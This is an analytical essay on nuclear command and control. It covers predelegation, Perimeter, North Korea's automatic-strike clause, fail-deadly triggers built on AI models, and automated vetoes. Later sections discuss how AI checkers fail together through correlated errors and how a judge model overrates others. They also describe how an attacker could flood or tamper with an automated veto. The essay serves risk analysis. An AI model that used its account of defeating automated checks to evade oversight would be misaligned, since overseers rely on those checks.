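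Civil aviation deals more directly with the fear of blame. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and hazards from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This largely removes the incentive to stay silent that Sagan describes. NASA also has no airline or air traffic service of its own to protect. The reporting system is only one of many reasons flying has become much safer.

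A nuclear force could give a similar role to an office outside the chain of command whose staff held the necessary clearances. The force would have fewer incidents to learn from than airlines do, and could share fewer of them. Speakers at a National Academies workshop discussed such barriers to using warning signs from small incidents, even in industries that collect them systematically. Paying people for reports could also backfire. Sagan tells of a programmer at Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant who reported a virus in the safety computers in 1992. Investigators concluded that he had planted it to earn a bonus for improving safety.

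In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) is more optimistic than Sagan about changing such incentives. He thinks managers and regulators can engineer a safety culture by changing the conditions in which people work.

### Making near misses visible

Automatic records would help because they do not depend on an operator's willingness to report. The hypothetical order-checking program could log every score, including those of forgeries it rejected. At the strict setting, about 23 in 1,000 forgeries would score above 2, half the score needed for acceptance. If a software update raised every forgery's score by 1, that number would rise to about 159, and an engineer would see the change at once. The expected number of accepted forgeries per 1,000 would rise only from 0.03 to 1.4, so testers who counted only acceptances could easily miss the change.

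This works only if dangerous forgeries behave like ordinary ones. An attacker who knew the model well might write a message that scored 7 on the first attempt, without leaving any near misses in the log.

Engineers can also test barriers separately. If two barriers each fail less than once in 1,000 trials and their failures are independent, both will fail together less than once in a million. About 3,000 failure-free trials of each barrier can support the claim about its individual failure rate, far fewer than a direct test of the pair would take. Sagan's warning about hidden common faults applies to the assumption of independence, so testers would also have to look for a power supply, code or data source that both barriers share. Reason adds that elaborate layers of defence can make a system opaque to the people who control it.

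Simulators could run the whole arrangement through thousands of staged crises and count how often only one barrier remained. They would miss failures that nobody had thought to program, but fail-safe reviewers could track the count between reviews.

### Data that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to plant harmless faults. Inspectors could disable a backup radio in some units and a practice weapon's safety device in others, then record how long each unit took to notice and report the fault. If units found both kinds equally quickly, the claim that they notice readiness failures first would look much weaker. The faults would have to be about equally easy to see, or the test would measure the difference in visibility instead.

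A service could also introduce confidential reporting at some bases a year before others. If the high-reliability school is right, reports of minor problems should rise first at those bases, and inspectors should later find fewer serious ones. On Sagan's view, officers may keep hiding the faults that most embarrass their superiors.

For machine learning, reviewers would need test results from every update, including versions that developers rejected. They could then check whether gains in detection, speed and availability tend to come with worse results in staged tests of wrongful use. They could also compare systems for which the Barrier Removal Board waived a test with similar systems that were tested. Reviewers would need to run the waived tests afterwards, because a system may have no recorded faults only because nobody looked for them.

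## Who or what may fire when leaders cannot be reached

Every nuclear state has to decide in advance what its forces will do if its leaders are killed or cannot be reached, even though no drill can fully reproduce the leaders' deaths. Forces that wait for orders may never retaliate, but letting them fire without orders risks starting a war over a communications failure such as a broken cable.

### Assertive and delegative command

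Under assertive command, units cannot fire their weapons without the centre, whereas under delegative command they can, and sometimes they also have the authority to do so. In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992), Feaver asked what pushes a state towards one or the other. Reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles and arrived at two propositions.

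His first proposition concerns trust between political leaders and the military. Where the military is strong and fairly independent but stays out of politics, leaders can trust it enough to delegate. Where the country has a history of coups, or leaders have politicized the forces to control them, he expected assertive command. His second proposition concerns "time-urgency", or how much leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. This depends on how likely war seems, how vulnerable the weapons and the command system are, and what the weapons are for. The greater the urgency, the more likely a state is to delegate, because assembling weapons and sending out codes takes time.

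Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested both propositions on India and Pakistan. The first proposition predicts delegation in India, which had never had a coup attempt. Yet Indian civilians kept the warheads apart from the military's delivery vehicles, and only the central authorities could supply the two codes that had to be entered together to arm a weapon. Pakistan had experienced several coups, but its officers could reportedly assemble and release weapons if they thought it necessary. The second proposition fit the evidence little better, because both countries faced a stronger rival next door and still chose opposite systems.

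Two cases cannot refute a general theory, and Pakistan is an imperfect test of this one because the army has held most of the power over the country's nuclear weapons. Generals who delegate to their own officers are not in the position of civilians who fear a coup. India's civilians had worried about their army after a lost war with China in 1962 and a military takeover in Pakistan. Arceneaux (2023) later wrote in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that assertive control typically results from political distrust of the military, which is close to what Feaver proposed. Distrust may therefore predict assertive control better than a country's record of coups does.

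The later paper also classifies states by when they delegate, rather than whether they do. Somebody in the field has to fire the weapon, so every state must eventually hand over the ability to do so. Delegative systems do this in peacetime, assertive ones late in a crisis, and "conditional" ones early in a crisis, when leaders quickly assemble weapons, remove locks and pass control to commanders. Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea in the conditional group and China in the assertive one.

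*A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang 2019) describes Pakistan as another early delegator. Its weapons seem to be under tight central control in peacetime. If the Indian army mobilized, however, Pakistan would probably send its units short-range nuclear missiles with few physical controls left on them. An inspector who visited in peacetime could therefore give Pakistan a low *u* and learn almost nothing about *u* during a mobilization.

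### Authority, ability and silence

Authority to fire means having permission, while ability means having everything needed to do it, including the weapon, the means of delivery and any codes. Narang stresses the difference because a state can hand over one without the other. If Blair is right about the Minuteman code, American missile crews before 1977 had the ability to launch without the authority. A general whom the president had authorized to retaliate, but who lacked the codes, would have authority without ability and could not retaliate after the president's death.

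A force also needs a default for when messages stop. A fail-safe design leaves the weapons unused after a fault or loss of contact, while a fail-deadly design leads towards use if contact or the leaders are lost. Narang associates fail-safe forces with assertive command and fail-deadly forces with delegative command, but the association is loose. For example, Strategic Air Command's recall rule was fail-safe, even though its bomber crews had the ability to fire.

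### Eisenhower's advance permission

Predelegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) takes its title from the best-known American example. In May 1957, President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons under written instructions if there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. He wrote parts of the documents himself and told his defence secretary to brief the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

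Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, and it covered more than air defence. A plan called Furtherance provided, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or could not be found. Millions of people could therefore have died in a country that had not attacked. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

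The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions in 1976. But Schwartz and Horowitz write that presidents up to Reagan, who left office in 1989, delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Whether any such delegation remains in effect today is not public.

Feaver and Geers see advantages in predelegation. It costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack. The president keeps the legal authority and can take back control if contact returns. The alternative is to wait for the constitutional line of succession, which runs from the vice president through congressional leaders to the cabinet. An attack might kill many of these officials, and few of the survivors would be ready to manage a nuclear war.

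But a commander with this authority must have everything needed to issue a valid launch order. A coded lock that only the president could open would make the authority useless when the president could not be reached. An unjustified order from that commander would look authentic to everyone further down the chain, so message authentication, which normally helps both *u* and *f*, would offer no protection against it.

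Feaver and Geers think the case is stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear missiles for shooting down bombers. These have to be fired very quickly, and most would explode over the United States and Canada instead of enemy territory, which makes escalation less likely. Eisenhower recognized that this might not reassure America's allies, and he personally helped handle the problem.

### The letters in British submarines

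Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every Trident missile submarine, to be opened only if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. These "letters of last resort" stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. A letter might order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the commander. Outsiders cannot tell whether the British force is fail-safe or fail-deadly, and this may change from one prime minister to the next.

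The letter supplies only authority, because according to Narang the crews already have on board all the information they need to launch without contact. The physical barrier to unauthorized use is therefore the crew, whoever is prime minister. Before opening the letter, the commander must also decide whether Britain has been destroyed or is merely out of contact.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union is said to have built a system to help with that decision. Horowitz and colleagues pieced together how Perimeter worked, mostly from interviews with former Soviet officers:

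1. Someone switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shaking and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked for communications with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, the system passed launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Accounts of the delay range from about 15 minutes to an hour.
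5. The officers would launch rockets that flew over the country and radioed launch codes to missiles in their silos.

Some of the officers said the Soviet Union had studied or developed such a system but never put it into service. Others said it was active but did not make clear how much of it was automatic. Both groups could be right, since the denials may refer to a version with no people in it. Their accounts do not establish what Russia operates now.

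Former Soviet officers explained that Perimeter, a fail-deadly system, was meant to make their own leaders slower to fire, because leaders could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. The Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about the system, although a threat can deter an attacker only if he knows about it.

Perimeter kept humans in the final step, but it bypassed the normal layers of command between them and the leaders. A duty officer could presumably have refused to launch, but he would seem to have had little basis for refusing if all he knew in the bunker was what the sensors reported and that the telephone line was dead.

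### North Korea's law and constitution

In September 2022, North Korea passed a law that reserved decisions on nuclear use to Kim Jong Un and set out what would happen if an attack threatened his ability to make them. If hostile forces endanger the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The law also created a command organization to assist Kim. According to *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, this organization's role will probably be nominal, and the automatic clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

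In North Korea's law, "automatically" may only mean that officers must carry out the plan without waiting for a new order, not that a machine fires. The law would then be like Eisenhower's instructions, but stricter. Its threshold is much lower than Perimeter's, because the command system only has to be in danger and no nuclear explosion is required. A conventional strike on a bunker could be enough. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command. An enemy would probably jam that network as soon as a crisis began.

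North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026 and put the text online in November, confirming earlier reports that it had strengthened Kim's authority (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). According to Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to the nuclear forces command. Kim appoints the members of that command. On Bulin's reading, its head could now decide on retaliation under delegated authority, which suggests that the change provides for a human successor rather than a machine.

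In May, IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* reported that the constitution requires an automatic strike. But it may have confused the constitution with the 2022 law, because the clause it quoted matches that law almost word for word.

Bulin thinks the amendments were probably a response to the American seizure of Venezuela's president and the killing of Iran's supreme leader earlier in 2026. Those events cannot explain the automatic clause, which is more than three years older. Analysts linked that clause to fear of a "decapitation" strike in 2022, as in Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. South Korea and the United States had rehearsed such strikes in joint exercises.

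### Where a machine fits in

The grid below sorts five designs by who holds the authority to fire once the leader cannot be reached, and by what happens if nothing changes.

| Holder of authority | Weapons stay unused | Outcome left open | Strike expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders or their lawful successors only | India's coded weapons | | |
| The leader, through instructions given in advance | | British letters | North Korea's 2022 law |
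| Commanders or duty officers | | Eisenhower's predelegation | Perimeter |
| A machine | | | |

Some of these placements are debatable. Perimeter belongs one column to the left if its duty officers were free to refuse, and North Korea belongs one row down if Kim has delegated his authority under the new constitution. The bottom row is empty because none of the five lets a machine make the final decision. The imaginary backup launcher described earlier would go at the right-hand end of that row. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be close by, though it would respond to incoming weapons rather than to silence.

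Automation can move a design up the grid as well as down. A ruler who fears a coup, like the one Horowitz and colleagues described, could use a machine to send his orders directly to the launchers. His generals could then neither block an order nor fire without his key. A milder example is an American system that entered service in 1968. Once a person had started it, it could transmit launch orders even if the command centres were destroyed afterwards. In both cases the machine transmits a decision that somebody has already made, so if the leader dies before making one, the weapons are not fired.

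A machine that fires when certain conditions are met is a form of predelegation, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, with a computer in place of an officer. The two differ in how they handle situations the leader did not foresee. Feaver and Geers note that written instructions have to be tight enough to restrain a commander and loose enough to fit events that nobody can imagine. An officer can notice that the situation is not what the leader had in mind, while a rule-based program would apply the conditions as written. A learned model might cope with a wider range of situations, but the leader would not know in advance how it would interpret them.

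Feaver's two propositions help to explain who might want such a machine. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to keep control at the centre, while one who fears a decapitation strike has reason to delegate it. A ruler who fears both cannot solve the problem by relying on officers alone. A machine seems to solve it, since it would not join a coup and could still work after his death. North Korea's leader fits this description fairly well, though nothing public shows that he has built one. He would still have to trust the people who programmed and maintained it, and they could do more damage than a single disloyal general.

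### A trigger that fires on silence

Suppose a force fires whenever it has lost contact with its leaders for 15 minutes. Innocent causes, such as a power failure or a software fault, produce such a loss once every ten years on average. The yearly chance of a nuclear attack that kills the leaders is 1 in 1,000, and such an attack always breaks contact. Under these assumptions, there would be about 100 innocent losses and one attack over 1,000 years, so only about 1 in 101 triggers would come from an attack.

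Under Bayes' rule, further evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by the probability of that evidence if there was an attack, divided by its probability if there was not. Silence alone gives odds of 1 to 100. Suppose the force also requires a report from sensors that detect 95 percent of attacks and give a false report in 1 percent of losses of contact that have an innocent cause. Their report multiplies the odds by 95, which makes them 95 to 100, so a trigger is about as likely to be false as real.

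Next, the designers add an AI model that analyzes all the available data and judges whether an attack has taken place. If it has the same error rates as the sensors, and its errors are independent of theirs, the odds rise by another factor of 95, to about 90 to 1.

But the model probably uses data from those same sensors. Suppose the model also reports an explosion in half the cases where the sensors wrongly report one. Its report then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

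| Conditions for firing | False triggers | Share of triggers that are real | Chance of firing after a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 in 10 years | 1% | 100% |
| Silence and explosion sensors | 1 in 1,000 years | 49% | 95% |
| The same, plus an independent AI model | 1 in 100,000 years | 99% | 90% |
| The same, but the model repeats half of the sensors' false reports | 1 in 2,000 years | 64% | 90% |
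| The same, but the model always repeats the sensors' reports | 1 in 1,000 years | 49% | 95% |

An ordinary test might not reveal the problem, because a model that repeats half of the sensors' false reports can still be wrong in only 1 percent of innocent losses overall, the same as the independent model. Testers would have to check how it performs when the sensors have already failed. With these numbers, that happens once in 1,000 years, so they would need to simulate it.

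The 1 percent figure for the sensors may be optimistic too, because whatever broke contact could also have disturbed them. An earthquake can cut cables and shake seismic instruments. A conventional bombing campaign can do both repeatedly while giving an AI model plenty of evidence that a war is under way, and the model would then mistake a conventional war for a nuclear attack.

Waiting longer before firing is a simpler safeguard. If only one innocent loss of contact in ten lasts for an hour, the odds that an attack caused the loss are 1 to 10 after an hour's wait, instead of 1 to 100. The explosion sensors then raise the share of real triggers to about 90 percent without any AI. Waiting delays the response, which matters little for a submarine at sea but a great deal for missiles in known locations.

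Perimeter's designers reportedly used this kind of delay and also kept the system off outside a crisis. Keeping it off limits the time in which a false trigger can happen, but the benefit is reduced because jamming, cyber-attacks and conventional strikes would make a loss of contact from non-nuclear causes more likely during a crisis.

Human duty officers add protection if they have information the machine lacks. Suppose they reject 90 percent of false triggers and 10 percent of real ones, independently of the sensors. If a launch also required silence from leaders and sensor readings that indicated an attack, about 90 percent of launches would follow a real attack. Officers who could see only the machine's conclusion would probably do much worse, and giving them a second telephone line to the outside world might help more than improving the algorithm.

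Unreliable communications greatly increase the share of triggers that are false. If contact failed once a month instead of once in ten years, more than half of all triggers would be false, even with a system that combined silence, sensors and an independent AI model. A state with a fragile command system has the strongest motive to adopt a fail-deadly default, but it would also have the most false alarms from it.

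As with the imaginary backup launcher, whether a launch on a false trigger adds to *u* depends on what the leader authorized in advance, although the missiles would hit the same places either way.

### Which default deters better

Supporters of fail-deadly defaults argue that if killing a handful of people would stop a whole arsenal from firing, an enemy has a strong reason to try it. Feaver and Geers consider defeating this plan the main benefit of predelegation. Narang reports a similar argument from Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, who suggested that Pakistan's battlefield missiles must be able to fire if their communications fail, because otherwise India could stop them by jamming a radio link. Handing the decision to a machine may make the threat of retaliation even more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz found in some of their experiments.

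Defenders of fail-safe defaults reply that an attacker already faces a large gamble, because he has to kill every successor and cut every link without being able to practise. China seems to accept this reasoning. Narang places it among the states that hold back the ability to fire until very late, possibly until after they have suffered a nuclear strike. Arceneaux considers assertive control the least dangerous kind in a crisis, though he admits that it may leave a state unable to retaliate. Early delegation can make a rival think an attack is coming, and it puts commanders under pressure to use their weapons before they lose them.

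The enemy also has to know about a fail-deadly threat and believe it. Perimeter was secret, and although North Korea published its law, that does not prove the machinery exists. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automates its threat to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel. This works only if the other driver sees that the wheel is gone, and software is very hard to show to an enemy. Feaver and Geers add that a state that reveals too much about its arrangements helps the enemy find a way around them.

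Surviving leaders may also want to stop retaliating, either because the attack was smaller than it looked or to seek a ceasefire. Under predelegation, authority should return to them once communications recover, but Feaver and Geers doubt that this would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis. A fail-deadly force may still be firing when contact is restored.

The earlier numbers allow a rough comparison if we assume that a launch on a false trigger is as bad as a nuclear attack. A fail-deadly default is worthwhile only if the attacks it prevents outnumber the false launches it causes. With silence and sensors alone, it causes one false launch in 1,000 years, which equals the entire risk of attack, so it would have to deter every attack to break even. With the AI model that repeats half of the sensors' false reports, it would have to deter half of attacks, and with the independent model only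 1 in 100.

So the two sides could agree about deterrence and still disagree about the system. A slight deterrent effect is enough to justify it for someone who believes that the safeguards are independent, but someone who suspects that a single cause could make them fail together needs an enormous one. A state with submarines and durable communications can also get much of the deterrent benefit by waiting longer, because its attacker has to expect retaliation anyway.

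### Records that could decide it

The risk of a false trigger can be studied with ordinary methods. Military communicators could log the length and cause of every loss of contact, along with the output of the explosion sensors and any AI model at the time. Ten years of logs would not include a nuclear attack, but they would show how often contact is lost for harmless reasons and whether the safeguards tend to fail on the same days. Engineers could also stage failures by cutting the links and corrupting the sensor data at the same time.

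Deterrence is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. War plans would be the best evidence. Blair described Perimeter in the New York Times in October 1993. If American planners then dropped Russian command posts from their target lists because they no longer expected killing the leaders to prevent retaliation, the fail-deadly argument would be considerably stronger. South Korean and American plans for strikes on North Korea's leadership before and after September 2022 would be a second test. If the plans stayed the same, historians would still need to find out whether the planners were undeterred or doubted that the machine existed or would work.

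## Automated checks that can refuse but not fire

A state that worries more about wrongful use than about a failure to retaliate can build a machine that, unlike a fail-deadly trigger, can delay or block a launch but never start one. The machine could replace one of the two people whom the two-person rule requires, or it could serve as a veto alongside both of them. In either design, a weapon fires only if the machine allows it and at least one person consents.

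If a hacker takes over a veto that was added to two people's checks, the most he can do to *u* is return it to its level with the two people alone. If the machine replaces one of the two people, however, it supplies half of the consent needed to fire, so a hacker who controls it needs only one disloyal officer instead of two. If every launch centre ran the same software, one successful attack would give him half of the required consent at all of them.

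### What the second person has to do

According to the National Park Service, the two key switches in a Minuteman launch centre were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not turn both. A machine could easily turn the second key. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires much more than turning a key, and software could meet some of its requirements better than others.

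| Requirement for each team member | Could software meet it? |
|---|---|
| Holds a reliability certificate | Not in the same way. Debts and drinking are irrelevant to software, but the people who write and update it would need certificates |
| Knows the safety rules for the task and has completed the training | Yes, for written procedures |
| Can promptly detect a wrong act | Yes for codes and switch positions, but only with good sensors for a hidden tool or an altered part |
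| Stops the act immediately | It could lock a switch but not restrain a person |
| Reports violations | Yes, automatically |

Software is therefore better suited to checking a launch order, where the inputs are few and already digital, than to watching a technician repair a warhead.

As written in 2013, the two-person rule would not let software count as one of the two, because it requires at least two authorized persons in any area where someone could tamper with a weapon. Section 1638 might allow software to replace one of them, since the other would still have to act. An opponent could reply that removing the second person compromises "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which the section also protects.

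The rule makes an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the security of a weapon. War plan exercises do not count. A program would need a way to recognize a real emergency, or it might stop a lone airman from moving a weapon away from a fire. But if the airman could switch off the check by declaring an emergency, a rogue airman could do the same.

Several other provisions are meant to make the two people less likely to fail together. Two people with only interim certificates may not form a team, and a guard who controls entry to an area may not form one with someone inside it. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to secrets about bypassing a weapon's protections from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. The same principle would keep engineers who know how to defeat a checking program away from the weapons it protects.

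The American Minuteman force offers a partial precedent for replacing a second person with equipment. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* reports that a change allowing one Minuteman officer to sleep on duty cut crew numbers by a third. The sleeping officer stayed in the launch centre, so the equipment took over some of his monitoring, but a launch still required his consent.

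### How much a second checker adds

If two checkers each wrongly approve one in 1,000 forged launch orders and their errors are independent, they will both approve one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each checker's errors have a cause that defeats both, such as a stolen code. The shared cause alone produces a joint failure rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The remaining errors coincide less than once in a million, so the total is about 5.1 in 100,000, some fifty times worse than with independent errors. (All these rates are illustrative.)

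| Share of errors with a common cause | Both checkers fail together |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 |

In the 5 percent case, reducing each checker's independent errors tenfold would hardly change the joint rate, because almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding another excellent checker vulnerable to the same cause would not help either. Adding a mediocre checker that missed 1 forgery in 100 for unrelated reasons would reduce the joint rate to about 1 in 2 million.

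A machine might be a useful partner for a person even if it made more mistakes than a second person would. Two officers have usually had the same training and may be tired at the same hour. Software doesn't get tired, but it is more likely to fail on an unfamiliar input. The benefit depends, however, on the person and the machine using different information and reaching their judgments separately.

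### Two people watching the same machine

People may also stop checking separately once they have a machine to follow. The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, tested whether a second crew member prevents this and reported the work in *Automation*. Skitka et al. (2000) later published the comparison in an aviation psychology journal as *Automation bias and errors*.

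The researchers had 144 students fly a simplified flight simulation, 96 in two-person crews and 48 alone. An automated aid told participants when to respond to events, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told participants that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and maps were always correct. Both crew members were supposed to monitor events, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had to solve multiplication problems.

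On average, participants failed to respond to 1.85 of the six events the aid missed and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with normal training to 2.59, but did not help them notice events the aid missed.

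Solo participants missed an average of 1.85 out of six events, so if two people had checked independently, both should have missed only about 0.6. For wrong instructions, the average would have fallen from 3.25 to about 1.8. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, the study would probably have detected benefits this large, though it could have failed to detect small ones. The second person was therefore clearly not an independent check.

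It is less clear how far this applies to missile crews. The students were not professionals, nobody's life depended on their answers, and the multiplication problems gave the co-pilots a reason to stop watching. Skitka says automation bias also appeared in a parallel study of two-person pilot crews, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison. Missile crews also follow a stricter procedure, which requires both officers to act. But if both act because of the same instruction on a screen, the procedure does not make their judgments independent.

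### Two models checking the same order

A state could also use a second model, from another company, to try to catch the first one's mistakes. Most of the recent evidence on whether this works comes from language models, which might not be the software used to check launch orders.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models agreed more often on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.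 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

Upgrading both checkers could therefore make them more likely to fail together. Suppose an upgrade halves each checker's error rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but raises the share of errors with a common cause from 5 to 20 percent. The joint failure rate would rise from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a buyer who tested each checker separately would miss the increase.

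*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If two order-checkers each failed once in 1,000 and their failures were correlated at 0.77, they would fail together about once in 1,300, so the second would add almost no protection. This estimate is rough, because forecasting errors differ from rare failures to detect a forgery.

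Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent of questions. If the models had been equally good and their errors independent, each would have had to be wrong about 76 percent of the time for this to happen. Errors can coincide simply because some questions are harder than others, and well-made forgeries would have the same effect.

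A veto rule could let any one of the 15 models block an answer, without requiring a majority. At least one model was correct, and so could have objected, on 98.4 percent of the questions. But a single mistaken model could also block a correct answer, so this rule would lower *u* and raise *f*.

Correlated errors can also make a checker look better in tests than it is when another model grades it. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. A military could overrate a checker in the same way if it used one model to grade how well another detects forged orders. To avoid this, it would need to grade the checker on orders that people already know to be forged or genuine.

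Pairing different kinds of check is likely to work better than pairing models from different developers. An ordinary program can compare codes, and engineers can inspect its rules. A learned model could check the order's timing and route through the network for anything unusual, so it might flag an order sent with a stolen code. But it could also misclassify the disruption of a real war as an attack on the network and block a genuine order.

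### What a veto would cost

Suppose a crew that receives a wrongful order would carry it out once in 10,000 cases. If a machine then checks the order and wrongly allows 5 percent of those the crew would have carried out, wrongful use falls twentyfold, to 1 in 200,000 cases.

Suppose also that the people fail to carry out 1 percent of valid orders and the machine blocks 2 percent of those that reach it. Adding the machine then raises *f* from 1 percent to 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3 percent. These figures are also illustrative, and *u* and *f* here mean the risk in a single case.

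The machine's 5 percent error rate applies to forgeries good enough to fool people, which may be much harder to detect than those in an ordinary test. A machine that accepted only 1 forgery in 1,000 in an ordinary test might still accept half of these, and the veto would then only halve *u*.

The veto cuts *u* twentyfold but raises *f* by two percentage points, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of order arrives. If a wrongful launch and a failed valid order are equally harmful, the veto is worthwhile when wrongful orders are more than about 208 times as common as valid ones. With one valid order every 1,000 years, the veto would reduce expected harm if wrongful orders reached a crew more than about once every five years. If a failed valid order is less harmful than a wrongful launch, the veto is worthwhile at a lower rate of wrongful orders.

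How the failures are distributed also matters. If separate machines at 400 missile silos each blocked 2 percent of valid orders independently, about eight missiles would fail to launch and the rest could retaliate. If a single central machine blocked 2 percent of valid orders, there would be a 1 in 50 chance that none of the missiles launched. The average number of failures is the same, but the risk to deterrence is very different. Identical software in every silo could behave like the central machine, because every copy might block the same unusual order.

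### An adviser that argues for restraint

A machine can also encourage restraint without the power to block a launch. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Jaganath Sankaran (2019) proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that a nuclear alert was false and present it to decision-makers. No public proposal since then seems to have given such an algorithm the power to block a launch.

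Sankaran distinguishes two kinds of stress on people in the nuclear chain of command. One comes from too much information and too little time, and warning systems already reduce it by filtering and combining data. The other comes from the moral weight of the decision and the fear of starting a war by mistake. He thinks AI may improve speed and data processing only slightly, but could do more to ease this fear by testing an alert from several perspectives.

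His examples are people who doubted alarming evidence. When signs of a Soviet alert appeared during the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots recommended against raising American readiness. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The same year, Petrov dismissed a Soviet satellite warning partly because he did not believe anyone would start a war with only five missiles.

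An algorithm could include Petrov's reasoning as a rule that flags warnings of very small attacks as doubtful. But that rule would not have flagged the 1979 tape if the tape simulated a large attack. Perroots's decision is harder to turn into a rule, because the board thought that he chose correctly but didn't know enough to justify his choice.

Sankaran would train the algorithm on earlier false alerts and warning-system failures, which are few and have different causes. There are also no records of a real missile attack on the United States, so a model trained only on past nuclear alerts might learn to classify every alert as false. Missile tests and simulations could supply missing examples, but they would reflect their designers' assumptions about how a war would begin.

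Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on Cold War doctrine and given the launch decision might have chosen to fire in crises where people held back. Sankaran's adviser would not make that decision, but training it on scenarios based on the same doctrine could lead it to rate a mistaken warning as credible.

The adviser's silence could also increase the danger. Suppose the adviser finds strong evidence against an alert in 80 percent of false alarms and, mistakenly, in 5 percent of real attacks. A president who thinks an attack is 50 percent likely should lower that estimate to about 6 percent if the adviser finds such evidence, but raise it to about 83 percent if it finds none. An adviser designed to prevent a mistaken war could therefore make a president more willing to launch in response to a false alarm it missed.

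Designers could avoid this by having the adviser always argue for restraint, whatever the evidence. The president then could not use its conclusion to judge whether the attack was real. The adviser could still be useful if it suggested specific checks, such as calling a radar station directly.

### Triggers, overrides and less careful people

An enemy who cannot launch a state's missiles may still want to prevent their launch, and an automated veto gives him a way to try. The 2 percent rate of blocked orders assumes ordinary conditions. Someone who had studied the machine might make it block every valid order, either by flooding it with forgeries until it locked or by tampering with its inputs so that real orders looked suspicious.

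This could also make a launch on a false alarm more likely, because a government that no longer trusted its own safeguard might act sooner on a doubtful warning. In the earlier example, a government with a 90 percent chance of being able to retaliate after waiting would act only on a warning it thought more than 90 percent likely to be real. If the enemy had a 30 percent chance of blocking the retaliation through the veto, that threshold would fall to about 71 percent.

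Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the machines off shared networks and by using different software at different sites. They can also make a veto expire after a fixed delay unless a person confirms it, though the delay would be riskier for missiles in silos than for submarines. Designers would also have to decide what happens if the machine loses power. If a machine without power blocks launches, an enemy can disable the force by cutting the power. If it allows launches, a rogue crew can remove the check the same way.

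The obvious remedy for a mistaken veto is to let people override it. American missile forces already do something similar with human vetoes. The U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* explains that a Minuteman launch requires votes from two crews. If one launch centre tries to inhibit an authorized launch, several others can override it.

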